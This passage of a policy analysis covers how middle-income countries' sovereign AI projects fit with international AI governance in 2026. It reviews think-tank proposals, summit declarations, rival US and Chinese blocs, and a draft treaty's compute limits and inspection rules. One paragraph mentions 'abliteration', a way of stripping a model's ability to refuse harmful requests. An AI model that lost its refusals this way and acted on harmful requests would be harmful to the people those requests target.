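In a Nigerian reply to Leicht, Oladimeji objects that Leicht is really writing about Canada, the EU and Britain, and argues that in Nigeria, teaching officials about AI risks serves both the national interest and global safety. An official who understands how AI can be misused will protect Nigerians better and have more to contribute at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. This is a good answer to the claim that the two goals compete, at least for countries that are only starting to build expertise.

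### The answers of Chatham House and Brookings

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four ways for middle powers to gain more control over the AI they use. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. They can align with one superpower, as the UAE has with the United States. They can share costs and bargain as a bloc, as the EU does, or hedge by combining suppliers from several countries, as Japan does.

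Middle-income states may struggle with the requirements or risks of each route. Specialising requires an existing industrial strength. The UAE got good terms because it had capital and energy to offer. Chatham House says hedging suits countries with deep technical expertise, such as Singapore and Japan, and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

Of the four, sharing helps international agreements most. Chatham House recommends that partners harmonise their procurement standards to bargain with technology companies, and their procurement contracts could also require safety tests. But its researchers are as pessimistic as Leicht about global coordination. According to Schwab and colleagues, they expect it to stay blocked while private companies hold the data on what models can do and rivalry prevents binding commitments. They expect that to change only after a cross-border AI crisis.

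Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends "modular sovereignty", which means controlling a few important layers and accepting dependence at the others. Countries would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, but each would control its own applications. Brookings agrees with Leicht that regulation without capability is weak, and calls such regulation "dependence management". Unlike Leicht, it sees a middle ground between giving in to Washington and confronting it. European, Japanese and South Korean companies supply machines, materials and memory chips that American technology depends on. Brookings thinks those countries should not use these supplies as a threat, but that mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint.

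India, Indonesia and Brazil have no such supplies, and Brookings builds its coalition around Europe, Japan and South Korea. But the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge points out that a country can have influence at any point in the supply chain. Middle-income countries host data centres, and an inspector cannot enter one in Johor without Malaysia's consent. No system for tracking chips would work without the cooperation of the governments whose ports and companies smugglers use. Hosting therefore gives a government more influence over a future treaty than a national language model does.

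### What governments signed in 2026

India hosted the year's main AI summit in New Delhi in February, the fourth since Britain began the series in 2023. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration. It is voluntary and contains no limits, compulsory tests or deadlines. Its main theme is wider access, for example through a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Several AI companies separately promised to improve testing in more languages, which may help Indian users more than the declaration does. On the day the summit opened, Leicht argued in the newsletter *Threading the Needle* that the best international AI policy is to fix national strategies.

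The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025, both limited to non-military AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who write an annual report on the evidence. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which plans to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Neither can impose anything on a government, but the United States still voted against the panel's members in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against them, and 117 countries voted in favour.

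In September, leaders made stronger demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross dangerous thresholds. Twenty countries, including Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, signed at the launch, as did the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number at 26.

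Brazil and Indonesia were not among the signatories at launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that India, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, the United States and China had not signed either, but added that not signing is not the same as opposition.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories and notes that the text sets no shared risk limits. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

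Eight of the nine governments are high-income and Sierra Leone is low-income, so no middle-income government had signed, though parts of the text concern such governments directly. Signatories agreed to publish the results of their model tests in a standard format and to build a shared public collection of them, which would help a ministry that cannot afford its own tests. The developers who signed also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of removing a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, but wanted to keep the benefits of open-weight models. Most national projects depend on open-weight models, so their governments have a strong interest in any rules that follow from this statement.

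Two proposals are still open. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so the work will fall to a successor. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" in a speech (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it when it chairs the G20 in 2027, an ambition already reported after the Paris meeting (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026). India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa are all G20 members, so the compact would bring in several large countries that stayed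 out of the Paris Call.

| Initiative | Middle-income participants | What it involves for a state without a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi declaration, February | India and many others | Voluntary sharing of tools and good practice |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all UN members | Attending, and proposing scientists |
| Call for Control, September | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and others | Common standards, incident reports and work on a new institution |
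| Paris Call, November | None by 10 November | Common tests, alerts about incidents and protection for whistleblowers |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November | Addressed to all countries | Negotiating a framework within a year |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks |

The United States and China both endorsed the Delhi text, which commits them to nothing, but neither joined the Call for Control or the Paris Call. This fits Leicht's view of American policy. It also counts against the pessimistic argument, because the states that matter most stayed out for reasons unrelated to sovereign AI in middle-income countries.

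Earlier negotiations left out many middle-income states. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Schwab and colleagues report that five of them were Latin American and the other six were rich. No government from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part.

### The right to build

India made the clearest claim to a right to build AI. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly in September that every country should be able to develop AI suited to its own goals. He also warned that misuse of AI was worsening bias.

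Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, complained that the Global South was hosting data centres while others made the decisions about AI. He wanted developing countries to become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets". He was asking for a share of the technology and a say in the rules, and a treaty could provide both.

Other governments at the same meeting wanted countries to share more rules. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called for shared safety requirements for the most capable models. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, a middle-income country, said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border.

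India's claim to a right to build its own models does not conflict with testing. India could have signed the Call for Control and kept all its models, because the Call would require companies to test frontier models but would not stop any country from building models. Kazakhstan, which has three national models, signed it. The claimed right would be an obstacle to a treaty only if the treaty capped training at a level that national projects could reach.

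### Pax Silica and China's organisation

The United States and China are also forming their own groups of countries. Pax Silica, the American group on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September, according to Brookings. They include India, Kazakhstan and El Salvador, as well as richer members such as Japan, South Korea and the EU. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

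The United States may try to stop Pax Silica members from joining initiatives that conflict with it. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. According to Brookings, the draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

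The draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that its wording could cover any independent effort, including one among middle powers. Read strictly, it might also cover a new international institution of the kind that the Call for Control proposes, if Washington disliked the institution's rules. The practical question for a middle-income government is whether joining one group would prevent it from joining any other.

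*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes middle powers caught between the United States and China as "technological swing states". Kazakhstan is the best example, because it belongs to both groups and signed the Call for Control. Such a state could host talks or train inspectors whom both sides accept. It could also play the two sides against each other to get cheaper chips. Its membership doesn't show which it will choose.

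Rival blocs of countries are a bigger obstacle to a worldwide agreement than national AI models are. Each leading power offers countries technology and expects loyalty in return, which gives small states a reason to avoid rules their patron opposes. A state with its own chips and downloaded models has a little more freedom to disagree, which supports the optimistic argument about sovereign AI. However, no middle-income government has yet used that freedom to push for stricter rules on frontier AI.

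### A national training run under a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft treaty that would affect national projects most. The institute, an American organisation, expects superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop development, possibly for decades, until it can continue safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist today.

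The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place must keep them in a monitored facility. The draft lets people keep using existing models.

| National project | Size | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by a ministry | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Free |
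| Sherkala's extra training (Kazakhstan) | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free |
| EKA-1 (India) | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Sarvam's planned model | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| African Compute Initiative | About 100 chips | Monitored facility |
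| India's compute portal | 38,231 chips | Monitored facilities |

The rows for models assume the models have not been trained yet, since the ban covers only new training runs. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Brazil or Mexico could afford, would be illegal because it is three times the limit. India could still repeat the Sarvam 105B training run if the coalition approved.

Adapted models are harder to classify. Training Sherkala took a fifth of the compute that would require approval. But Meta used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train the Llama model it was adapted from, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. If the coalition counted that compute too, Sherkala would need approval. Most middle-income countries adapt foreign models, so whether the original model's training counts would matter more to them than the ban itself.

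Training times explain why the limit is as low as 16 chips. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's run, 16 H100s do about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, in 24 days and 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban, in about six and a half years. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore break the approval rule fairly quickly but would need years to break the ban. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in under 40 days.

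The limit would also cover many harmless clusters. A ministry that only wants to answer citizens' questions with a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100s, so it would have to admit inspectors. In the early years, the inspectors would need continuous physical access. Some of the machines would hold health or tax records, so the ministry would have to keep its data separate from the inspectors' work. India's portal would be especially hard to monitor, because more than a dozen companies own its chips and rent them to hundreds of users.

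### What a government would want in return

A middle-income government would lose less from this treaty than the ban suggests, because the model it was barred from building would probably have been weaker than one it could already download. Open-weight models are currently a few months behind the best closed ones, and a worldwide halt would keep that gap from widening. A ministry that had downloaded a strong model could use it for years without falling behind. The government's main losses would be future improvements, many of which would have been free, and the chance to build a strong domestic industry.

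The unfairness would be much more visible, because American companies could keep using models they had trained with a hundred times the permitted compute, while India could not train one at three times the limit. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a similar inequality. The draft agreement also starts with only the United States and China on its governing council. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, which might include India but probably not Egypt or Kenya.

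India would therefore first demand a seat on the council, or at least an approval process that neither leading power controls. No Indian government would let Beijing decide whether Sarvam may train a Hindi model, and for the same reason India would resist Chinese inspectors in its data centres. Regional inspection, like that of Brazil and Argentina, would not solve this because India's neighbours include its main rivals. India would more readily accept inspectors from neutral states who work for a technical agency.

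Governments that buy American chips would want a guarantee of supply firmer than the informal assurance India got after Washington's intervention in June. Under a treaty, the leading powers could promise not to cut off chips, cloud services or models to any state that passed the treaty's inspections. Scher and colleagues already propose rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure. The promise of supply would probably be the easiest concession for Washington to make and the most valuable one for a government in Jakarta or Brasília.

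Governments would also want a share of what the frontier companies keep. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) pairs restraint in the most destabilising uses of AI with benefit-sharing mechanisms. Sharing benefits could mean giving Brazil's security agencies the tools Brazil was refused this year for finding software flaws. It could also mean frontier companies fine-tuning their existing models in Javanese or Kazakh, which takes so little compute that the draft would not restrict it.

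If rewards fail, Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions, and they allow for other ways to disrupt a project that aims at superintelligence. Coercion would probably work on a poor state that imports all its chips. It would be much harder to use against India, and the threat could confirm the suspicion that the treaty exists to preserve two countries' lead.

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. Middle-income governments could take that step without waiting for the United States or China, by each publishing a register of its state-funded clusters above 16 chips, with their location, owner and main use. Most of these registers would be short, and compiling them would give officials practice in the counting and checking that any later agreement would need.
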